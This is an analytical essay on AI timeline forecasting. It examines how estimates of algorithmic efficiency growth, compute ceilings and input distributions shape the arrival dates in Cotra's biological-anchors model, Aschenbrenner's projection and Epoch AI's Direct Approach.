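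The rate has a much larger effect in this calculation because it changes both the remaining gap and the speed at which developers close it. The last result also shows that some combinations of rate and requirement don't fit what has happened. For example, efficiency can't have grown 50x a year since 2020 if the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who samples the two numbers independently will include such combinations unless they remove them.

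### When the rate cancels out

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress doesn't affect the arrival date when a forecaster measures the remaining gap in units of past progress and expects growth to continue as before.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is close to this type. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027, four years after GPT-4. Suppose that a past jump took t₀ years, while compute grew by h₀ OOMs a year and efficiency by a₀. The size of the jump was t₀ × (h₀ + a₀). If AGI needs one more jump of the same size, the wait is

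T = t₀ × (h₀ + a₀) / (h + a)

If compute and efficiency keep growing at their old rates, the two sums are equal and T = t₀. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the past jump was larger in effective compute, but also that developers will cover the next one at a proportionally higher rate.

Training compute grew about 10,000-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 1 OOM a year. The table applies the formula to one more such jump and compares it with a fixed gap of 8 OOMs.

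| Efficiency growth per year | Size of the jump (OOMs) | Years if compute still grows 10x | Years if compute grows 3.6x | Fixed gap of 8 OOMs, compute growing 3.6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.2 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 3x | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 10x | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 50x | 10.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

If compute kept growing at its old pace, the wait would be four years at every rate of algorithmic progress. If compute grows at the slower 3.6x a year, the waits differ by only 1.3 years, compared with 5.8 years for a fixed gap. The waits differ at all because a lower estimate of algorithmic progress attributes more of the past jump to compute, so a slowdown in compute lengthens the wait more.

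Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithms would each add about 0.5 OOMs a year. At that combined pace, a jump of 4.5 to 6 OOMs after GPT-4 would be complete between late 2027 and early 2029. His argument for 2027 also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

#### The same cancellation in time-horizon forecasts

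Forecasts based on METR's time horizon can work in a similar way. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from this relation:

growth of time horizon = slope × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

All three growth rates are logarithmic. The slope is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The three researchers attribute any growth that compute doesn't explain to algorithms, so an error in the slope causes an offsetting error in the rate of algorithmic progress.

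For example, suppose that time horizons double every seven months and compute grows 3.9x a year. If the slope is 0.454, which is the paper's estimate, efficiency must be growing about 3.5x a year. If the slope is half that, efficiency must be growing about 48x a year. These rates are near opposite ends of the working range, but both are consistent with the same observed trend.

They also give the same forecast if the trend continues. Seven more doublings of the time horizon would need 4.6 OOMs of effective compute with the higher slope and 9.3 with the lower one. But effective compute would be growing twice as fast with the lower slope, so both would take 49 months. Multiplying seven doublings by seven months per doubling gives the same answer without an estimate of algorithmic progress.

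The same reasoning applies to the capability scores that Ho and colleagues use, where k is the slope. A lower k implies faster algorithmic progress, but it also means that each additional point of capability takes more effective compute. Much of the uncertainty in the rate therefore need not affect an arrival date forecast from the capability trend.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker extend the idea to a future in which compute growth slows. They multiply future growth in compute by the ratio of past growth in time horizon to past growth in compute, so they need no separate estimate of algorithmic progress. But this works only if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the forecast would require an estimate of how much of the past trend they caused.

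#### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation removes uncertainty about the level of the rate, but not about changes in it. If efficiency grew 3x a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and continues at that rate, another jump of the same size would take 5.7 years with compute growing 3.6x a year. If efficiency growth has since sped up to 10x a year, the same jump would take 3.8 years. This kind of forecast depends more on whether reasoning models caused a lasting acceleration than on whether the average rate over the past decade was 3x or 10x.

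The cancellation also doesn't apply when the requirement comes from outside the trend, such as from an estimate of the computation in a human brain. A new estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't change how much computation a brain performs, so the faster rate brings the date forward by the full amount.

A forecaster who measures the gap in past jumps also has to decide how many jumps are needed. Aschenbrenner assumed that one would be enough to reach AGI. With compute growing 3.6x a year, each additional jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would add about five to six years to the wait, at any rate of algorithmic progress in the working range.

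## What did the biological-anchors forecast assume, and what did its error cost?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, made when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three and a half years. This was too slow, since the working range of 2x to 50x a year implies a doubling every 2 to 12 months. She based her compute requirement on biology rather than on past progress in AI, so nothing in the model offset the error. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which many forecasters now consider late. In 2022, Cotra moved it to 2040.

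The evidence of error is stronger for the forecast's assumption about algorithmic progress than for its date. Researchers have roughly measured algorithmic progress since 2020, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so critics can only compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts.

### How the model works

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a single transformative model. Epoch AI's summary of her report splits this question into how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when developers could afford that much, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

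To estimate the requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. There are several ways to count this, so she used six "anchors":

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons.
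- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that computes about as much per second as a brain. They differ in the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The short horizon runs up to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years.
- The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

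Cotra gave each anchor a weight, a probability distribution over the requirement, and its own forecast of algorithmic progress. The ceiling in the last column is the most that better algorithms could ever reduce the requirement from its 2020 level.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
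| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For three of the anchors, Epoch AI's summary gives medians that differ from the original forecast's by up to a factor of ten.

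The halving times mean that efficiency grows 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Cotra assumed the slowest progress for the anchors with the lowest compute requirements, reasoning that if transformative AI needs little compute to begin with, researchers have less room to reduce that requirement.

For a given year, let C be the training compute that a developer could afford, and let Aᵢ be the efficiency gained since 2020 under anchor i, in OOMs. The probability that the compute is affordable is then

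P = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(log₁₀ C + Aᵢ)

where wᵢ is the anchor's weight and Fᵢ(x) is the probability, under that anchor, that the requirement is below 10ˣ FLOP. Faster algorithmic progress raises Aᵢ sooner, but Aᵢ can never exceed its ceiling.

C depends on spending and hardware. Cotra expected developers to increase their spending rapidly until 2025 and then double it every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

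These assumptions gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued the method for the limits it sets on the arrival date.

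### Where the halving times came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which estimated a halving time of 16 months from only six models. She also took a longer series from their paper, which tracked commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems. The time needed to solve them on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

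The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She did not examine it in detail because it mostly predated the deep-learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. She relied on a summary from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew the results and thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

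Cotra then lengthened the halving times, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but they cannot yet work directly on transformative AI and have to make progress through proxies. Training a transformative model might also require separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control. She gave no formula for the adjustment, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about its size and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

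Both reasons were sensible, but the evidence also allowed for much faster progress. Hernandez and Brown reported efficiency doubling times of 25 days to six months on tasks other than image classification. Cotra could have widened her range to reflect these, even if she doubted that such rates would last.

Her forecast also covered gradual progress much better than breakthroughs. She considered the chance that a new idea would make an impossibly expensive training run feasible, but a halving time can't represent such a sudden change.

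### Does correcting the rate repair the forecast?

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the forecast's late date mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Citing a comparison with Epoch AI's data, Alexander says Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3x a year, while it actually grew 3x. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close to what happened. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

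Alexander's figure of 1.3x fairly summarizes six different rates, because weighting Cotra's halving times by her confidence in each anchor gives about 1.36x.

Cotra expected physical compute to grow about 2.8x a year (3.6 ÷ 1.3), compared with 3.6x in the Epoch AI data. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the forecast's shortfall in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

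Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. A simple check starts from the 2053 median he uses, 33 years after the report, and assumes constant growth. At 3.6x a year, effective compute would rise by about 18.4 OOMs in that time. The table shows how long the same rise takes with faster algorithmic progress and Cotra's growth in physical compute unchanged.

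| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra) | 3.6x | 33 | 2053 |
| 1.7x (halving every 16 months) | 4.7x | 27 | 2047 |
| 2x | 5.5x | 25 | 2045 |
| 3x (Alexander's correction) | 8.3x | 20 | 2040 |
| 10x | 28x | 13 | 2033 |
| 50x | 138x | 9 | 2029 |

Raising efficiency growth to 3x moves the median 13 years earlier, to 2040. Correcting physical compute as well moves it only about two years more. By this arithmetic, Alexander is right that the error about algorithmic progress affected the forecast most. The corrected date also falls within the range of current opinion he describes, from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

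Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving times explains less than half of those 13 years. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the median would have been about 2047. Most of the error came from relying on image classifiers. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while frontier AI still had many left to make. The slow progress that Gundlach and Byrnes find in small language models fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

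The corrected median falls between 2029 and 2045, depending on which rate in the working range of 2x to 50x is used. Even the slowest of these rates gives a date eight years earlier than Cotra's, so we can be more confident that her rate made the forecast too late than we can be in any particular replacement date.

Alexander also cites a rerun of Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's numbers, which gives AGI in 2030. That model includes AI speeding up its own development, so the result doesn't show how a corrected rate would change Cotra's forecast.

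#### The ceilings matter as much as the rate

The constant-growth check is flawed because it implies a gap of 18.4 orders of magnitude, while Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about twelve. At 3.6x a year, developers would close the smaller gap by 2042, not 2053.

Cotra's date was later because growth in her model slows. After 2025, her assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithms combine to give growth of only 2.3x to 2.6x a year, depending on the anchor, and all three eventually reach a limit.

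The limit on algorithmic progress creates a problem for Alexander's correction. At 3x a year, efficiency gains starting in 2020 would reach a ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude in about four years and one of 3 orders of magnitude in just over six. If a forecaster corrects the rate but keeps the ceilings, the forecast will show algorithms improving quickly for a few years and then stopping.

A rough reconstruction of the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025, as Cotra forecast, and gets 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, as she assumed in her 2022 update. Spending then doubles every two years, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The table shows how long it takes until the developer can afford the median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

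| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Ceiling | Years after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years (Cotra) | 3 OOMs | 14.6 |
| 3x a year | 3 OOMs | 14.4 |
| 3x a year | 5 OOMs | 7.0 |
| 3x a year | None | 6.0 |

With the ceiling at 3 OOMs, more than doubling the yearly factor brings the date forward by only about two months. Under Cotra's rate, algorithms would almost have reached the ceiling by the late 2030s anyway. Reaching it sooner helps little, because the developer still has to wait for spending and chips to close the rest of the gap. With a ceiling of 5 OOMs, the same change brings the date forward by more than seven years.

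Alexander's claim therefore holds only if correcting algorithmic progress means raising the ceilings too. Recent progress gives some reason to raise them. If efficiency has grown 3x a year since 2020, the total gain passed 2 OOMs in 2024 and had reached almost 3 by 2026, with no clear sign of stopping. At 10x a year, it would have passed every ceiling in Cotra's table. But at 2x a year, the gain would still be below 2 OOMs, which would not yet contradict any of her ceilings. Cotra's doubts about narrow benchmarks also still apply.

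Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and criticised her use of fixed values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out, almost as an aside to an argument about Moore's law, that her algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

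#### Progress that a halving time leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, also criticized the forecast because he expected new methods to use computing power in ways that Cotra's calculation didn't cover. A smooth halving time wouldn't account for such a shift. Alexander replies that no such shift has occurred. He regards the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as interesting, but too small to show up across twelve orders of magnitude.

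Yudkowsky has replied that he didn't mean only a departure from deep learning, and that a smaller change within it would be enough to upset the forecast. Reasoning models seem to be a change of that size. The 3x estimate excludes them, so they don't explain the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and even a corrected rate of 3x may leave out part of the progress since 2020.

### What happened when superforecasters supplied the inputs

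The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides an independent test of which inputs matter. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into the model while keeping Cotra's compute requirements.

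| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar uses 2.5 years for the growth of spending in Cotra's model, slightly slower than the two years in Epoch AI's summary.

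With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves from 2050 to about 2090, and the probability by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%. According to Hadshar, the biggest cause of the delay was slower growth in spending, followed by slower falls in the price of compute. But the superforecasters expected algorithmic efficiency to improve faster than Cotra did, which on its own would bring the date forward.

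The superforecasters' figures imply that in 2050 the largest training run would cost only about $300 million, more than 3 OOMs less than in Cotra's model, and that each dollar would buy nearly 2 OOMs less computation. Their faster algorithmic progress makes up for very little of this difference, because even at Cotra's rates, algorithmic progress would already have reached its ceiling for five of the six anchors by 2050. The evolution anchor would have about half an OOM of progress left.

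Hadshar also tested a slower rate. The superforecasters had predicted progress on ImageNet, so their answers did not include Cotra's adjustment for harder tasks. Hadshar multiplied their halving time by 1.7, a rough estimate of that adjustment, which raised it to 2.72 years. The results barely changed because the forecast puts ceilings on algorithmic progress. A 3-OOM gain takes 16 years at the faster rate and 27 years at the slower one, so both reach it long before 2090. Without ceilings, algorithms would supply more than half of the growth in effective compute, and the slower rate would probably have changed the results more.

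The test therefore doesn't contradict Alexander. It compares halving times of 1.6 and 2.72 years, or growth of about 1.5x and 1.3x a year, both well below the working range. It also keeps the ceilings that make the rate unimportant. By the time Hadshar wrote, Epoch AI had estimated from historical data that the halving time was nine months.

The superforecasters' other answers don't deserve much weight as predictions. By 2023, developers had already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters predicted for the largest run of 2024. The 2090 median is the output of Cotra's model, not their own forecast. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35%. Most of them probably wouldn't have accepted her framework.

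### Was the requirement the bigger mistake?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's framework in a post under her 2020 announcement. He compared it to the models climate scientists use and argued that all AI timelines should start from some version of it. But he thought that her distribution over compute requirements should be substantially lower, and that it might fall faster than she projected, which is an objection to her rate of algorithmic progress. He later recalled that putting his preferred values into her spreadsheet gave a median of around 2030.

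Hadshar agrees that the model is very sensitive to the requirement. With a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' pessimistic inputs are consistent with very short timelines. Cotra also considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report. The three neural-network anchors differ in their horizon.

Alexander replies that the choice of anchor made little difference. He argues that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible case, a brain-sized model that has to handle tasks lasting hours to days. Removing all the other anchors hardly changes the result.

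This reply shows that the odder anchors, such as the one based on evolution, didn't distort the average, but the average could still be wrong. All three neural-network anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computation and the same method for working out how much training a model needs. If either is too high by several orders of magnitude, all three anchors are too high, and averaging them doesn't cancel the error.

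In the reconstruction above, replacing the medium-horizon median with the short-horizon one, while keeping Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, brings the date forward from about 2040 to 2033. Keeping the medium horizon but raising efficiency growth to 3x a year without a ceiling brings it forward to 2031. Since either change alone makes a late forecast early, getting a date close to current opinion by correcting the rate is weak evidence that the compute requirement was right.

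Making both changes gives a date of 2026, or 2028 with Epoch AI's higher figure for the short-horizon median. Those dates are at or before the early end of Alexander's range for current opinion. A forecaster who fully accepts both criticisms would have to explain why transformative AI isn't already here or about to arrive.

### Would a better rate have changed the published date?

The calculations so far assume that Cotra would have changed only one input. One commenter on Alexander's retrospective doubted this, suggesting motivated reasoning rather than dishonesty. The commenter thought social pressure might have more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable again.

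Alexander replied that he had taken this possibility seriously but found less support for it the more he looked. Cotra had hardly any studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, and most of her other inputs turned out to be about right. He argued that the forecast would still have been much too late even if she had adjusted the image-classifier rate upwards instead of downwards.

The shortage of studies explains why Cotra started from a slow rate, but not the size of her adjustment, the ceilings or the weights on the anchors, all of which she set by judgement. Her 2022 update also shows how much freedom the model allowed her. The commenter counted about five changes that together made her median ten years earlier, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed most of them to further thought and discussion, not to events in the world.

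None of this shows that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to keep her original date. Kokotajlo was similarly accused of choosing inputs to suit an intuition about 2030. He replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuition, though he accepted that people often fit models to their intuitions and that his own still played a central role. Intuition may have played a similar role for Cotra. If so, a different rate could have moved the date she published by less than the 13 years found in the constant-growth check, which holds everything else fixed.

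## How do forecasters represent uncertainty about the rate?

Cotra gave each of her anchors one fixed halving time, so the spread of dates in her forecast came mostly from uncertainty about the compute requirement. Other forecasters have tried to include uncertainty about algorithmic progress by adding high and low cases, letting readers change the rate, drawing it at random from a distribution, or stating a range by judgement. None of these methods guarantees that the range is wide enough. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model handled the uncertainty in more detail than most, yet it implied only about a 3% chance of progress at 10x a year or faster, and Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10x.

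### High and low cases

The simplest method is to run a model with a best guess for the rate, then again with aggressive and conservative values. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the biological-anchors method on Cold Takes, presents Cotra's results as this kind of range.

Hadshar also ran an aggressive and a conservative case when putting the XPT superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. Their median answers gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of about 2090. The aggressive case gave 32% and a median date of about 2065, and the conservative case gave 7% and a median date after 2100.

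These cases are easy to read but hard to interpret as probabilities. Hadshar set chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress each to its 5th or 95th percentile at the same time, and treated the results as equivalent to a 90% interval. That is right only if the three inputs tend to move together. If they were independent, normally distributed and equally important, a result as extreme as the aggressive case would occur about 0.2% of the time, not 5%. The range also doesn't show which input causes the spread.

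### Would a distribution have saved the biological-anchors forecast?

Marius Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency "as static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Alexander quotes this with approval in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis. That analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and put more weight on very early dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

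Hobbhahn was right about the fixed values, but replacing them with a distribution would have helped only if the distribution had been wide enough. The older evidence Cotra relied on suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, or growth of about 1.3x to 1.9x a year. With constant growth and her assumptions about physical compute, rates in that range give medians between about 2046 and 2054. A rate of 3x a year, which gives a median of 2040, is outside the range. To include it, she would have had to give weight to Hernandez and Brown's faster results on other tasks.

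Cotra set ceilings on total efficiency gains. With those ceilings fixed, varying only the rate in a sensitivity analysis would have made the rate look unimportant, so she needed a distribution over the ceilings as well.

### Letting the user choose

The Direct Approach model originally let visitors enter their own 10th and 90th percentiles for algorithmic progress and other inputs. Epoch AI disabled this feature in March 2024 but left the code available.

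The forecasting model gets its compute requirement from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors fall as developers add parameters and data. It estimates how much compute a language model would need for its scientific writing to be indistinguishable from a human expert's over roughly the length of a paper. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested two inputs to this estimate. Requiring the writing to be convincing over about ten times as much text moved the median date from 2033 to 2057. Assuming human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones at spotting the difference moved it to 2076.

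Changes in the other direction had much less effect, because the model takes into account that training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI. This kind of asymmetry is easy to miss in a published median, but controls make it visible.

But a control lets users see what follows from a rate, but it doesn't indicate how likely that rate is. It also tends to keep users near the default. When Convergence Analysis entered values too far outside the default range, the tool stalled. A forecaster would need to try such values if the default were badly wrong.

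### Sampling from distributions: the Direct Approach

The forecast comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates effective compute year by year, and records when it passes the amount required for transformative AI. The share of runs that pass that amount by 2050 is the estimated probability of transformative AI by 2050.

Epoch AI built the algorithmic part from three layers:

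- **A baseline rate.** This is the yearly growth in efficiency for computer vision, which a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.4 OOMs, or 2.5x.
- **A transfer multiplier.** Progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in vision. An internal poll supplied a lognormal distribution for the ratio. (A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long upper tail.) Its median is 0.66, with an 80% interval of 0.36 to 1.24.
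- **A ceiling on total gains.** Another internal poll supplied a lognormal distribution with a median of 5.2 OOMs and an 80% interval of 2.2 to 12.

At launch, the baseline also came from a poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI switched to the vision study in July 2023 and revised the interval again that October. The calculations below use the launch interval, which matches the formulas in the model's appendix.

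If a is the baseline multiplied by the transfer multiplier, and L is the ceiling in OOMs, the efficiency gain after t years is

G(t) = 10^L × (1 − exp(−10^(at) / 10^L))

Early on, this formula is almost the same as ordinary exponential growth, 10^(at). When uncapped growth reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the formula still gives 95% of the uncapped gain. The ceiling then takes effect within a few years.

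#### What each layer does

Multiplying the baseline by the transfer multiplier gives a median rate of about 2.3x a year, with an 80% interval of roughly 1.5x to 5.2x. The multiplier accounts for about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the rate, so most of the uncertainty comes from the poll on transfer rather than the baseline.

The multiplier lowers the median rate by a third, but it also makes very fast progress more likely. The baseline alone implies a 0.2% chance of progress of 10x a year or more, and the multiplier raises this to about 3%. That is still low compared with Ho's estimate, though the comparison isn't exact because Epoch AI modelled progress on transformative tasks and Ho estimated recent progress in language models.

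The table shows the years to arrival at these rates for the earlier example of an 8-OOM gap with compute growing 3.6x a year. "Slow" and "fast" are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the rate.

| Layers included | Slow | Median | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 8.8 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Baseline and multiplier | 11.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Both, with a ceiling of 2.2 OOMs | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The multiplier mostly adds late dates. A low ceiling removes nearly all the benefit of fast progress, as it did in Cotra's model. The median ceiling of 5.2 OOMs would barely change any of the waits in the second row.

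The limits on algorithmic progress and spending make the probability of transformative AI rise more slowly in later decades. With its mid-2023 defaults, the model gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050, but only an 80% chance by 2100. By mid-century, algorithms have reached their limit in most runs, and spending can grow only as fast as the world economy. If the requirement is very high, some runs never reach it.

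These numbers are out of date. Epoch AI later raised its assumption about spending growth and revised the baseline rate, and the final version of the page gives a median of 2029 and an 85% probability by 2050. Epoch AI said the results showed what extrapolating trends implies and weren't its researchers' overall view.

### Substituting the superforecasters' inputs

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced Epoch AI's assumptions about algorithms and spending with those of the XPT's superforecasters and experts, and kept the rest of the model the same.

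| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline algorithmic progress per year | 1.6x to 4.5x | 1.2x to 1.6x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch AI's input ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 90% intervals. Each output is an average of five simulations, because the results varied between runs.

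Slower growth in spending caused the largest part of the delay, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed, but slower progress than Epoch AI assumed. Their answers on algorithms also mattered more in the Direct Approach than in Cotra's model, because the Direct Approach has a faster default rate and generally looser ceilings.

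The superforecasters gave a narrow range for algorithmic progress. Its top, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, was below the 0.23 that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers. The superforecasters expressed more uncertainty in their written reasons. One team wrote that "no one seems to know" and thought stagnation might be as plausible as continued exponential growth.

Part of the explanation is how Hadshar built the intervals. The lower end is the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles, and the upper end is the median of their 95th percentiles. The intervals therefore reflect a typical forecaster's uncertainty but leave out much of the disagreement between forecasters, which combining their full distributions would have preserved.

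The superforecasters also had less evidence. They stopped forecasting in October 2022, two months before the analysis of computer vision that Epoch AI used.

### Intervals set by judgement

A forecaster can also look at all the evidence and state a credible interval, a range they think has a given probability of containing the true value. Ho gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Scher gives an 80% interval of 2x to 200x in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

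Judgement can take in problems that no formula in the original studies covers, such as missing data on post-training. But nobody else can reproduce it, and Ho says that his own answer might change with the day and what he ate for breakfast.

To run a simulation, a modeller also needs a full probability distribution, not just the two ends of an interval. Ho's interval is symmetric in OOMs, so a natural choice is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.55. But that gives a 3% chance that algorithms get worse every year, so the modeller has to cut the distribution off at zero or choose another shape. The shape at the low end deserves the most care, because slow rates move arrival dates more than fast ones do.

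### Treating inputs as independent

The Direct Approach samples algorithmic progress and spending growth independently, so a simulation can combine fast algorithmic progress with almost no growth in compute. That combination may be unrealistic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some methods save more compute the more a developer uses, so the measured gains from algorithmic progress would have been much smaller if training runs hadn't grown.

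Correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress can change a forecast substantially. Suppose compute grows either 3.6x or 1.3x a year and algorithmic efficiency either 10x or 2x, with each value equally likely. If effective compute must grow by 8 orders of magnitude, the four combinations give waits of 5.1, 7.2, 9.3 and 19.3 years. If the two rates are independent, each wait has a 25% chance and the mean is 10.2 years. If slow compute growth always coincides with slow algorithmic progress, only the shortest and longest waits are possible, each with a 50% chance, and the mean rises to 12.2 years.

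Sampling inputs independently can also make a forecast too wide. If the effect of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress are both estimated from the same capability trend, drawing them separately ignores how their errors offset each other.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for anchors with low compute requirements, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made algorithmic progress depend on compute. Davidson's takeoff model also includes the research and investment that drive both. Epoch AI notes that simple extrapolations may give wider distributions than such models and tend to overstate the chance of especially late dates.

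The remedy has a cost. Modelling a connection requires an estimate of its strength, which may be as uncertain as the rate itself.

### Holding the rate constant

The Direct Approach draws one rate of algorithmic progress at the start of each run and keeps it until the ceiling takes effect. Hobbhahn wanted distributions that change over time, so this only partly addresses his objection.

Using one rate for the whole forecast makes long forecasts very wide. With Ho's interval, ten years of constant progress gives a total gain of 3 to 17 OOMs. Drawing a new rate every year would make the forecasts too narrow, because good and bad years would average out. With a normal distribution, the ten-year interval would shrink to about 8 to 12 OOMs. The right width is probably somewhere in between, because some causes of fast progress last and others don't.

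The most common remedy is a ceiling on total progress, which prevents absurd totals but doesn't let progress slow gradually or speed up. The model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker does better, since a slowdown in compute gradually slows algorithmic progress too. Scher avoids the problem by forecasting only one year ahead, which isn't much use for predicting a distant arrival date. A simulation could also let the rate drift from year to year, with an uncertain long-run average. But the modeller would have to decide how quickly the rate drifts, and the historical data are too sparse to estimate that well.

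### Leaving out the chance that the model is wrong

A confidence interval usually assumes that the statistical model is correct, and the scaling law behind the Direct Approach shows how far off the result can be. The law comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper, and one of its parameters, B, describes how a model's errors depend on the amount of training data. Epoch AI drew B from a distribution with a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of 25. When its researchers later reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted the law, they estimated B at about 2,085.

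Convergence Analysis put the new parameters into a related version of the model. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The shift is smaller than the change in B alone would produce because other parameters changed as well. This error affected the compute requirement, but a similar error can affect a rate of algorithmic progress, as Whitfill's criticism of Ho's 2024 paper suggests.

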